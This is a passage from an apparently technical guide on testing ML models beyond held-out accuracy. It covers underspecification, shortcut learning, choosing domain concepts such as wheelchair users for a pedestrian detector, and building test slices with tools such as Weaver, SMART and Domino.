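| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise was enough to explain the variation in skin types II, III and V. Only type IV showed signs of a systematic difference, and the evidence is weak because four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. A company that tested one version of this model and found a gap between skin types could easily be seeing noise, or a gap that another version would not have.

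They found clearer differences in language. BERT is a language model from 2018 that developers adapt to particular tasks by further training. The team trained it from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated the test for other professions. The correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. Held-out performance hardly predicted which models relied on the stereotype.

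These results are consistent with those of Miller and colleagues. A model with 90% held-out accuracy will usually also beat one with 70% on a mildly shifted test. D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose held-out accuracy differed by a tenth of a percentage point, and a difference that small predicts almost nothing about which model will do better on a stress test. Developers choosing between finalists are often comparing models this close.

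### When higher accuracy predicts worse results

Under some shifts, the correlation is negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on data from the new hospital. The trend became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse correlations of varying strength in four of five further datasets.

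Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar held-out accuracy but widely different accuracy at the new hospital, which is how underspecification looks on such a plot. Developers who choose the model with the highest held-out accuracy will miss the models that are more accurate at the new hospital.

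Reliance on a shortcut can produce an inverse correlation, and errors in the training labels can contribute. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

On many benchmarks, models with higher held-out accuracy also do better on shifted data, which is odd if shortcuts are as common as the medical examples suggest. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They reason that a benchmark can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the label changes enough to hurt models that use it. They derived the conditions for this mathematically and found that a benchmark meeting them should not show a strong positive correlation between the two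 accuracies. They therefore call benchmarks with such a correlation "misspecified" as tests of reliance on shortcuts.

A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains will do well at a second hospital that also X-rays most of its patients after treatment, so that hospital's data will make the model look robust. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses pneumothorax to explain the problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examines datasets from two popular benchmark collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and reports that in most of the leading ones, accuracy on the shifted data still rises with held-out accuracy. It recommends looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual associations.

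This is a good reason not to treat the rising line as proof that shortcuts are harmless, but it does not show that the line fails to hold under most real changes of setting. A company applying its satellite model to the next year's images may face the sort of mild shift that Miller and colleagues studied, in which case the benchmark is a reasonable guide.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on domain concepts. Its method, OODSelect, takes shifted test sets on which models with higher held-out accuracy do better overall and searches for subsets on which those models do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*,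 chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

A search through thousands of examples will often turn up some subset with the desired pattern, so finding one proves little. These results are stronger evidence because some of the subsets are so large and their examples share recognisable features. They also show that a company could choose a detector that works better in a second city overall but worse for wheelchair users there.

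### Large pretrained models

Early evidence was mixed on whether broad pretraining prevents these problems. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a vast image collection. BiT averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, far better than the smaller classifier, and its versions varied less there. But on images with reduced contrast, the standard deviation of accuracy across BiT versions was 1.9 points, against 0.09 on ordinary images.

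Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied language models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They adapted two families of openly available models, OPT and OLMo2, to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

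| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (held-out) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models' held-out scores differ by two points, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS. A developer who ran only one of these shifted tests could have picked either model, depending on the test.

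Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a good result on one shifted test predicts a good result on another. All the scores tend to rise as a model trains, so they can correlate even if the tests have little else in common. To account for this, the team predicted each test's score at every stage of training from the held-out score, then correlated the prediction errors between pairs of tests. The same pair could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, with no clear trend by model size or training data. The study covers only one task, and the pretraining data may have included some of the test sets, but the results don't support replacing tests of separate requirements with one general robustness test.

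A model with more capacity can also do worse on shifted data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compares DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with a simple linear classifier on a popular collection of real and fake news. DistilBERT did better on held-out articles, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.999 against 0.991. On shifted data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 61%, against 95% for the linear model. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is very wide. The larger model seems to have relied more on the shortcut in the collection.

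Much larger models that accept images and text also make errors of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested such models on a benchmark built around misleading associations, and the best one scored 37.9%. Because the benchmark targets this weakness, the score does not indicate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Stronger models have also appeared since.

### Concept slices as predictors

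Concept tests might help predict a model's performance on other data when held-out accuracy does not. Yang and colleagues tried this in an exploratory experiment with sentiment classifiers. They adapted BERT 100 times to Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, changing only the random seed. The 100 models had similar held-out accuracy but performed differently on reviews from ten other product categories, such as films and television.

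The team scored every model on eight slices of the validation data, each defined by keywords. Two slices covered negation, and the other six covered "shifters" ("refuse", "doubt"), comparisons ("better", "than"), amplifiers ("very", "extremely"), reducers ("somewhat"), mixed opinions ("but", "although") and modality ("should have"). For each product category, the team fitted one linear model that predicted accuracy in that category from held-out accuracy alone, and another that also used the eight slice scores. They compared the two using adjusted R², which penalises each extra predictor, because even useless predictors raise ordinary R² a little.

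The slice scores significantly improved the prediction in five of the ten categories. Adding scores on randomly chosen slices, or random numbers, did not help similarly, so the benefit did not come simply from having more predictors. The slice scores also tended to help more for categories whose reviews were less like the home and kitchen reviews. Yang and colleagues suggest that when two categories are very similar, held-out accuracy already predicts well, so the slice scores can add little.

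The broad negation slice added little to the prediction because it was too similar to the whole dataset. The amplifier slice was almost as large, with 48.8% of the reviews, while the modality slice covered only 3.6% and was more distinctive. Other slices overlapped in what they measured, so once the prediction included one, adding another contributed almost nothing. The shifter slice alone improved the prediction in 20% of cases, and adding the modality slice raised this to 40%.

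Success in half the categories is modest, but keyword slices are crude, and the team dropped more careful ways of making test cases because they took too much manual work. The experiment also judges concept tests on a task that most of them are not meant for. A test suite of wheelchair users is useful if it shows whether a detector finds them, even if it does not predict average accuracy in another city.

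### Deciding whether to build a concept suite

Held-out accuracy is a good basis for a first selection when a developer has many models to choose from, expects only a mild change in the data and cares about average performance. Unlabelled data from the new setting can help check whether the change is mild enough. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies in the two settings fall on a line, so do the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer. The invented company could run a dozen detectors on unlabelled images from a second city and compare how often they agree there and at home. If the agreement rates do not fall on a line, the company should not trust the held-out ranking.

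A concept suite is worth building when failure on the concept would be serious, regardless of how common the concept is. The case is stronger if the training data may contain a shortcut, or if the remaining candidate models have nearly equal held-out scores. The subsets found by OODSelect show that measuring average performance on shifted data does not make a concept suite unnecessary.

Developers also need to rerun the suite each time they retrain a model, because a new seed can change how the model handles the concept without changing its held-out accuracy. They can also use this variation to choose a better model. If ten retrained versions of a detector all score 98% on ordinary images but miss between 5% and 30% of wheelchair users, the company can keep the one that misses the fewest without losing any overall accuracy.

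It should then test that version on wheelchair images that were not used to choose it, since the best of ten scores is partly due to luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that with very few cases, a long search over settings can produce a model that gets two minority examples right by chance and is chosen for that reason alone. In one of its experiments on photographs of faces, the model chosen by validation score did worse on the test data than another the researchers had already trained.

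## Choosing which concepts to test

The invented company could test its pedestrian detector on wheelchair users, children, people under umbrellas and hundreds of other groups, but each concept suite takes time and images. "The detector must work in city traffic" does not help it choose, because no single test case can show whether the statement is false. Getting from there to a list of testable concepts takes five steps:

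1. State where, when and for what purpose customers will use the model.
2. Collect candidate concepts from several sources.
3. Give each candidate a working definition and an expected answer.
4. Check how often it appears in the training data.
5. Rank the candidates and decide where to stop.

Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions in step 1 the operational design domain, which includes roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed practitioners and found that they struggle to specify requirements in advance and often rely on these domains and on scenarios instead. Their difficulties included specifying edge cases and breaking general requirements down into smaller ones.

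### Defining "pedestrian"

Even familiar concepts are hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which taken literally leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. It suggests writing "person" in the specification instead, but cyclists and drivers are people too, so the specification would have to exclude them.

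Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, which assumes that engineers can specify completely what each component should do. They argue that for a category like "pedestrian", rules give only part of the definition and people also need examples. One can state a sufficient condition, which picks out things that almost certainly belong. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. Leaving out the posture, they write it for an image I roughly as

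Ped(I) ≡ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I : Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′.

One can also state a necessary condition to rule things out. For example, an object at least eight feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian.

The formula defines one concept through four others, such as a leg, but the detector receives pixels, and nobody can fully specify any of these concepts in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They recommend a partial specification, made up of the strongest constraints that engineers can state, together with requirements on the data. Some constraints list changes that should not affect the detector's output, such as added snow or a different position in the image. Others use context, since a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

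The grounding problem is less serious for a tester than for a programmer, because people can judge test cases by eye. Two people can agree that a photograph shows a wheelchair user without defining a leg. They still need a rule for borderline cases, such as someone on a mobility scooter or someone pushing an empty wheelchair. Testers can also find concepts in failed definitions. For example, a test suite could include the people Salay and Czarnecki list as not fitting their sufficient condition, such as a person sitting in a wheelchair, one missing an arm and one whose head is behind something.

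In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) describe a partly automated way to build a network of linked terms that outlines what "pedestrian" covers in driving. Using the network, they noticed that a pedestrian dataset lacked wheelchairs. When they added wheelchairs and trained a detector on the result, it detected pedestrians more accurately. This was therefore a real gap, but one successful addition doesn't show how many of the network's other terms matter.

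An ontology, a formal map of a field's categories and their relations, can be used in the same way. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing training images of emergency vehicles with one ontology of the vehicles and another of image quality, to find variations that lack examples. This helps with step 4, but only for variations that someone put in the ontology.

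### Written rules, past errors and interviews

Laws and standards are a good first source of concepts because their writers have already decided what matters. Mozumder and colleagues, who developed the SeFaR method, used Virginia's driving code for their rule about not accelerating. But most rules describe situations, so a tester has to work out what those situations look like in the model's input.

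Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, did this for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, following draft aviation guidance. They started with the positions and angles an aircraft can have on its approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point. From these one can calculate where the runway may appear in the image. They then sorted the visible features by their role in recognising a runway:

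- Primary concepts are essential, like the runway's four-sided outline and main markings.
- Secondary concepts, such as a control tower, support the decision, but the model must manage without them.
- Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should make no difference.
- Quaternary concepts, such as a central road divider, show that the object is something else, in this case a motorway.

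This sorting gives each concept an expected result. For the invented detector, a zebra crossing is at most a secondary concept, so the detector must also find people where there is no crossing.

Past errors are another source of concepts to test. A radiologist found the problem with chest drains by looking through a network's mistakes. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) lists published complaints about unfair systems, with a possible test set for each. For the complaint that Nikon cameras reported Asian people as blinking, the test set is photographs of Asian people with open eyes. For the complaint that YouTube's automatic captions worked less well for women, it is recordings of women speaking.

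Such a catalogue contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Interviews with experts and affected people can reveal others, which is why HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, drew on them. For example, a wheelchair user might tell the invented company that parked cars often hide them from drivers.

### Tracing hazards to data in SMIRK

Hazard analysis starts from the harm a system could do and works back to the inputs that could lead to it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. It operates on rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two potentially fatal hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian,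 which the driver could not counteract.

The team linked its tests to these hazards through a chain of requirements. For missed pedestrians, the chain runs as follows:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Model | Identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds |
| Performance | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
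| Robustness | Identify pedestrians whatever their size, appearance or upright pose |
| Data | Include every type of pedestrian in the domain, speeds up to 15 km/h, distances of 10 to 100 metres and partly hidden people |
| Test slices | Near, far, running, walking, partly hidden, male, female and child pedestrians |

A matrix shows which data requirements support which safety requirements, so an assessor can see why the dataset contains certain images and whether any requirement lacks data.

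The slices revealed a weakness in detecting pedestrians partly outside the picture, whom the team counted as partly hidden. On the final verification data, the detector found 84% of them, compared with 97.9% of all pedestrians. Adding a filter that rejects unfamiliar images lowered the 84% to 78%. The team still concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, because no numerical requirement set a threshold for this slice.

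Traceability also cannot reveal a concept that the requirements leave out. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. The simulator supplied eight figures: men and women in various clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The data include no wheelchair users, but the matrix shows no gap because no requirement mentions them. This is acceptable for a demonstrator that must never control a real vehicle. The invented company would have to test detection of wheelchair users or warn customers that it had not.

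### Lists proposed by a language model

Testers who find a failure tend to keep looking for similar ones. To counter this, *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to suggest concepts to test.

The tester enters a seed concept, such as "pedestrian". Weaver queries the language model using 25 relations from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. One relation produces the request "List some types of", followed by the seed, while others produce requests about topics such as motives and locations. Weaver links the answers to the seed, then repeats the queries on those answers to create a second layer.

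The resulting network is too large to read through, so Weaver initially recommends ten concepts. It looks for the group G′ of k concepts that maximises

w_E(G′) + α · w_V(G′).

Here w_E is the sum of the distances in meaning between the chosen concepts, which measures diversity, and w_V is the sum of their relevance to the seed. The positive number α sets how much relevance counts. The list for "pedestrian" may include things that have little to do with traffic if α is too small, or consist of near-synonyms for "person walking" if it is too large. Finding the best group takes too much computation, so Weaver starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least. The tester can then expand any concept, request more or add their own.

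Yang and colleagues compared Weaver's networks with reference lists for four tasks, averaging 144 concepts each. The networks covered 90.6% of the reference concepts on average. For pedestrian detection, they covered 91.8% of the 146 concepts that Barzamini and colleagues had collected from documents. Yang and colleagues also checked 50 links from each network and judged 80.5% of them valid overall, but only 74% for pedestrian detection. Some of the concepts Weaver missed were very specific, such as "old photo" for hateful memes. Others were combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries.

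A tester may miss important concepts even when coverage of the reference lists is high. The coverage figure is for the whole network, but the tester starts with ten recommendations. The reference lists may also lack important concepts that nobody had thought of.

In a second experiment, 20 graduate students tested how well ChatGPT identified a text's stance on feminism or climate change. Each spent 30 minutes with Weaver and 30 without it. Yang and colleagues report that participants identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver, covering 47.7% more groups of related concepts, but found about 11 failing test cases either way. The researchers expect that testers would find more failures with Weaver in longer sessions, because those without it would run out of concepts, but they did not test this. In their pilot study, writing test cases took longer than finding interesting concepts, so a longer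 list of concepts may not help a team with only an hour.

Weaver's suggestions also influenced what people tested. Participants who used it explored violence much more often than those who didn't, but rarely explored topics like science and engineering, which the other group did consider. A team can reduce this effect by writing its own list of concepts before looking at the suggestions.

A more specific seed can also produce more useful suggestions. One developer working on a tool that explains code got only generic suggestions from the seed "challenges for summarizing a code script", but got much more useful ones when the seed specified novice programmers and code for data visualisation.

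### Checking the proposals against data

Weaver leaves it to the tester to find out whether the model fails on a proposed concept. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, automate this step for data in tables. Their system, SMART, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the dataset and proposes groups on which the model may do badly, with reasons.
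2. SMART translates each proposal into a condition on the data.
3. It compares the model's accuracy on that slice with its overall accuracy and discards proposals that the data do not support.
4. It writes a report.

In a medical example, one proposal was that the model did worse on elderly patients. SMART translated this into "age 72 or over" and found an accuracy difference of 19.4 percentage points. It also tested the model on patients with two or more additional illnesses. The difference there was 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.9), so SMART discarded that second proposal.

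An alternative to using domain knowledge is to search the data for weak slices. A program may try thousands of combinations of features, so some slices will look weak by chance. Correcting for many tests reduces these false alarms but makes real weaknesses harder to detect. SMART tests fewer slices and chooses ones that are plausibly weak.

Rauba and colleagues compared the methods in two experiments. In the first, they used prostate cancer data and measured the accuracy gap between the top slice from each method and the remaining patients in unseen data. In the second, they used simulated data, made a model worse on one, two or three of five groups, and counted how many of the affected groups each method missed.

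| Method | Accuracy gap, logistic regression | Missed, one weak group | Missed, two | Missed, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 37 points | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| SMART without the data check | 17 points | – | – | – |
| Sliceline | 26 points | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Autostrat | 24 points | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Pysubgroup | 23 points | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| Divexplorer | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 72% |

Without the data check, SMART did worse than three of the four search methods in the table, so the language model's suggestions were not enough on their own. The simulation may also favour SMART, because its data had columns for gender, race, age, income and education, which a language model would readily suggest. SMART could have more trouble finding a weakness linked to an unexpected feature.

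SMART also needs columns with meaningful names and enough cases in each slice. It could not test the invented detector on wheelchair users, because the company's data do not record who uses a wheelchair.

### Ranking concepts and combinations

Suppose a concept occurs in a share e of the situations the model will face, the model fails in a share p of those, and each failure causes harm s. The expected harm per situation is then e · p · s. A company may be able to estimate e from traffic counts and s from accident records, but it has to test the model to measure p. Before the test, a concept's scarcity in the training data is a rough sign that p may be high. It is only rough because detectors also missed many pedestrians with straight elbows, who were common in the data.

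The choice of accident records can change how concepts rank. Borg and colleagues cite Swedish figures in which women aged 20 or over make up 42% of pedestrians in accidents and 31% of those in fatal ones, while men of the same age make up 31% and 57%. Women would therefore rank above men by accidents but below them by deaths. SMIRK's dataset roughly follows the proportions in fatal accidents, but with a larger share of women to reduce gender bias.

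Multiplying the three factors can also give a low rank to a rare but deadly situation, such as a person lying in the road. The company should therefore keep every concept where a failure could kill someone, and use exposure and scarcity to decide which suites to build first. Salay and Czarnecki apply a similar principle to the data, asking for better coverage of higher-risk inputs.

Combinations quickly become too numerous to test. The SMIRK paper varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction, distance and starting side, along with the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. It reduced these to 25 system tests with pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once. This works well when failures depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss failures that require three.

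The 25 tests cannot cover all pairs, although Borg and colleagues say they do. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each test covers only one. For example, their list has no child walking straight towards the car. A team using pairwise testing should check the generated list and add any combination it has a particular reason to fear, such as a wheelchair user behind a parked car. The car hides more of a seated person because they are lower.

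### Who chooses and when to stop

Developers, drivers and wheelchair users may rank the same concepts differently. Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose letting everyone with a stake in a system contribute tests, including its developers, activists, journalists and affected individuals. Each test has a pass mark fixed in advance, and the system is fair relative to a collection of tests if it passes them all. They want people to respond to any claim of fairness by asking "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" Some tests can stay private so that developers cannot train on them. A test may contain a single example if one failure would be unacceptable, such as labelling a person in a photograph as non-human.

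This gives outsiders a say in what counts as a failure, but their demands may conflict. A disability group may want the detector to find every wheelchair user, while drivers may want the car never to brake for a mannequin. A more sensitive detector might pass the first test but fail the second. Lopez-Paz and colleagues deliberately do not combine the results into one score, so someone still has to settle the conflict. They also note that outsiders may be unable to query a private system. To stop people from fabricating failures, Lopez-Paz and colleagues would allow only real examples, but this would exclude generated images of concepts that are rare or dangerous to photograph.

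When ideas for concepts run out, trying a different source is better than stopping. In the Weaver experiment, participants without the tool increasingly returned to groups of concepts they had already covered, although other groups remained.

The overlap between independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many concepts are missing from both. Borg and colleagues used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how much work remained after reviewers had separately inspected SMIRK's documents. Suppose two people at the invented company list 24 and 20 concepts, with 15 in common. The second person found 15 of the first person's 24, or 62.5%. If the second person also found 62.5% of all the concepts, there are 20 / 0.625 = 32 in total. Together the two lists contain 29, so about three are missing. The estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same things, so they should have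 different backgrounds.

The company can stop looking for concepts when a new source adds none that rank high enough to test within its budget. It should reopen the list after an accident or when customers start using the detector in new conditions.

The table shows the invented company's list. Staff counted how often each concept appeared in 2,000 randomly chosen training images, which the camera cars had all taken during the day. The expected answer is "pedestrian" for every concept except the mannequin.

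| Concept and working definition | Source | Severity of an error | Exposure in use | Images in sample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user: seated in a manual or powered wheelchair, at least half visible | Exception to "standing on two legs"; disability group | High | Medium | 10 | Test first |
| Child behind a parked car: head visible, legs hidden | Hazard analysis; accident records | High | Medium | 4 | Test first |
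| Person sitting or lying in the road | Hazard analysis | High | Low | 0 | Test first |
| Wheelchair user behind a parked car: head and shoulders visible | Interview; combination of two concepts | High | Low | 1 | Test first |
| Person crossing with no zebra crossing in view | Known shortcut | High | High | 130 | Test second |
| Road worker in high-visibility clothing | Interviews with road crews | High | Medium | 12 | Test second |
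| Person under an umbrella that hides the head | Language model | High | Low | 25 | Test third |
| Mannequin in a shop window | Past false alarms | Medium | Medium | 6 | Test third |
| Any pedestrian at night | Accident records | High | None if customers follow the limit | 0 | Exclude night driving and tell customers |

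## Building test cases from real records and by hand

The invented company has wheelchair users at the top of its list of concepts, but it doesn't have a suite of wheelchair images yet. It could select images from those it already has, take new photographs, or make cases by hand. Existing images cost the least, but they contain only what the camera cars happened to pass. Cases made by hand can cover whatever the company wants, though they may look less like the images the detector will receive in use.

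### Slicing by recorded attributes and keywords

Slicing a test set by a recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the make of a scanner, takes minutes. Before scoring the slice, the tester should check a sample to confirm that the concept is there. If no recorded attribute marks the concept, someone has to label the data. The invented test set has 45 wheelchair users in 9,000 images, so staff would have to look through about 200 images to find one wheelchair user, and about 40,000 to build a suite of 200.

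Kale and Bajwa applied this method carefully in their audit. They used a balanced grid of X-rays, so every slice had more than a handful of images.

Selecting records by keyword is quicker than labelling them for a concept, but cruder. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, after both had been adapted to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. BERT was right on 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation, and RoBERTa on 93.9%. The researchers then wrote negative sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". BERT failed on 74.0% of these and RoBERTa on 30.2%. In a real review, other words often reveal the verdict, so a model can do well on sentences selected by keyword without handling the negation.

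A slice can also show a real gap but suggest the wrong cause. Chest X-ray models detect some conditions better in men and others better in women, even after training on equal numbers of each. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) examined this gap for pneumothorax, where models are known to use chest drains as a shortcut. In one public dataset, 49.5% of the men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of the women. In another, CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women without one. When the researchers gave both sexes in the CheXpert test set the same share of drains, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of the gap had looked for an anatomical cause but only ruled out breast shadows.

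### Automatic searches for weak slices

Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery, in which a program searches a model's results for groups of similar examples that the model handles badly. Other researchers had tried this before 2022, but Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave such methods a large common test and built the first one that also names the slices it finds. Domino works in three steps:

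1. Embed: a model trained on images and their captions, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do the texts that describe them.
2. Slice: the program groups images that have similar embeddings and also similar labels and model answers.
3. Describe: it compares each group's average embedding with those of thousands of phrases and prints the closest phrase.

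In the second step, image i belongs to slice j with a weight proportional to

P(S=j) · P(zᵢ | S=j) · [P(yᵢ | S=j) · P(ŷᵢ | S=j)]^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ the correct label and ŷᵢ the model's answer. With γ = 0, the program groups images by appearance alone. With a very large γ it would put all the invented detector's missed pedestrians into one group, whatever they looked like. A useful value lies somewhere between.

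Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings in which they knew the weak slice, because they had made it rare, given it wrong labels or tied it to another feature. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On slices that came from a shortcut, a simple baseline that only sorted images by label and the model's answer did better than Domino's grouping step. The researchers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security. Domino missed most of the known weaknesses, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has none.

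The chest X-ray study changed several parts of this procedure. Olesen and colleagues used the tested model's own internal representation of each image, grouped positive and negative images separately, and ranked the groups by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label of 0 or 1. For atelectasis, they looked at the best and worst groups of each kind and noticed cables from heart monitors. They then labelled only 400 images, 100 from each of these four groups. Among images without atelectasis, 95% of those in the worst group showed cables, against 10% in the best. Among images with atelectasis, 50% of those in the worst group showed cables, against 99% in the best. This pattern fits a model that uses cables as a sign of atelectasis, but the team did not balance the cables as it had the drains, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

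Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, object to using internal representations at all. They argue that training teaches a network to ignore differences in sharpness or noise, so a search through its representations may miss failures that those differences cause. They instead profiled each X-ray by how its signal divides between coarse shapes and fine detail, and grouped images with similar profiles. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and label proportions, in some cases almost twice as much. AUC was often much lower on images with unusual profiles, though sometimes it was higher. Neither the visible content of the images nor patient demographics readily explained the differences. A hospital could use such groups to decide which images to distrust, but testing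 a model against domain concepts requires groups that people in the field can name.

All these searches work only if the data contains examples of the concept. The invented company might find the wheelchair users it missed with such a search, but it would not find people lying in the road, because its sample contained none.

### Hard cases in annotated datasets

A dataset with detailed annotations allows a more directed search. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) built a collection called NOOCh by searching COCO for objects in unusual surroundings. COCO is a large set of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined objects and, in an extension, backgrounds such as grass and sky. The task is to determine whether an image contains an object of class Y.

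For each class, they first looked for other things that usually accompany it and take up more of the picture. The measure is

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present],

and C counts as a context cue for Y if A exceeds a threshold. This makes road a cue for cars and grass a cue for cows. An image is a hard positive if it contains the object but little or nothing of any of its cues, and a hard negative if a cue is prominent but the object is absent. Examples are the inside of an aeroplane, with no sky in view, and a dinner table without bowls. A second rule uses captions, and selects images that contain the object but have captions unlike those usual for it, or the reverse. Cows on a pavement are hard under the first rule. Cows on grass behind a giraffe are hard under the second, because the captions are about the giraffe.

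In nearly all of COCO's 171 classes, a standard network did worse on the hard images than on the others. Madras and Zemel kept the 12 classes with the largest differences and at least 50 hard images of each kind. On these, the network's average AUC was 0.865 under the first rule and 0.826 under the second. A training method designed to protect the worst-performing group of images raised these figures to 0.911 and 0.849. The same method raised the AUC from 0.691 to 0.929 on Waterbirds, an artificial test that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds. Someone who tested the method only on Waterbirds would have greatly overestimated how much it helped on COCO's real photographs.

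The search takes little effort once the outlines and captions exist, but a rule can pick out cases that don't matter. One hard positive for "car" was a living room with a toy car on a shelf, which no driving system needs to detect. The invented company could use the method to find images of people with no crossing or pavement in view as hard positives, and images of empty crossings as hard negatives. It would need both, because models that did better on hard positives tended to do worse on hard negatives.

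### Collecting new data

If the existing data don't contain the concept, the company has to photograph it. The best-known example is the test set that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected through a crowdsourcing platform for *ObjectNet* (2019). As in a controlled experiment, they randomized each object's background, its rotation and the camera's viewpoint. In the Bayes' rule calculation for surgical ink, the shortcut helped because ink was more common beside melanomas. With random backgrounds, every background is equally common with every object, so the corresponding ratio is 1 and a model gains nothing by using the background.

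ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 categories. ImageNet includes 113 of these categories, so researchers can test ImageNet classifiers directly on the 18,574 ObjectNet images in those categories. The classifiers' performance was 40–45% lower than on ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that the licence forbids using ObjectNet to tune any model.

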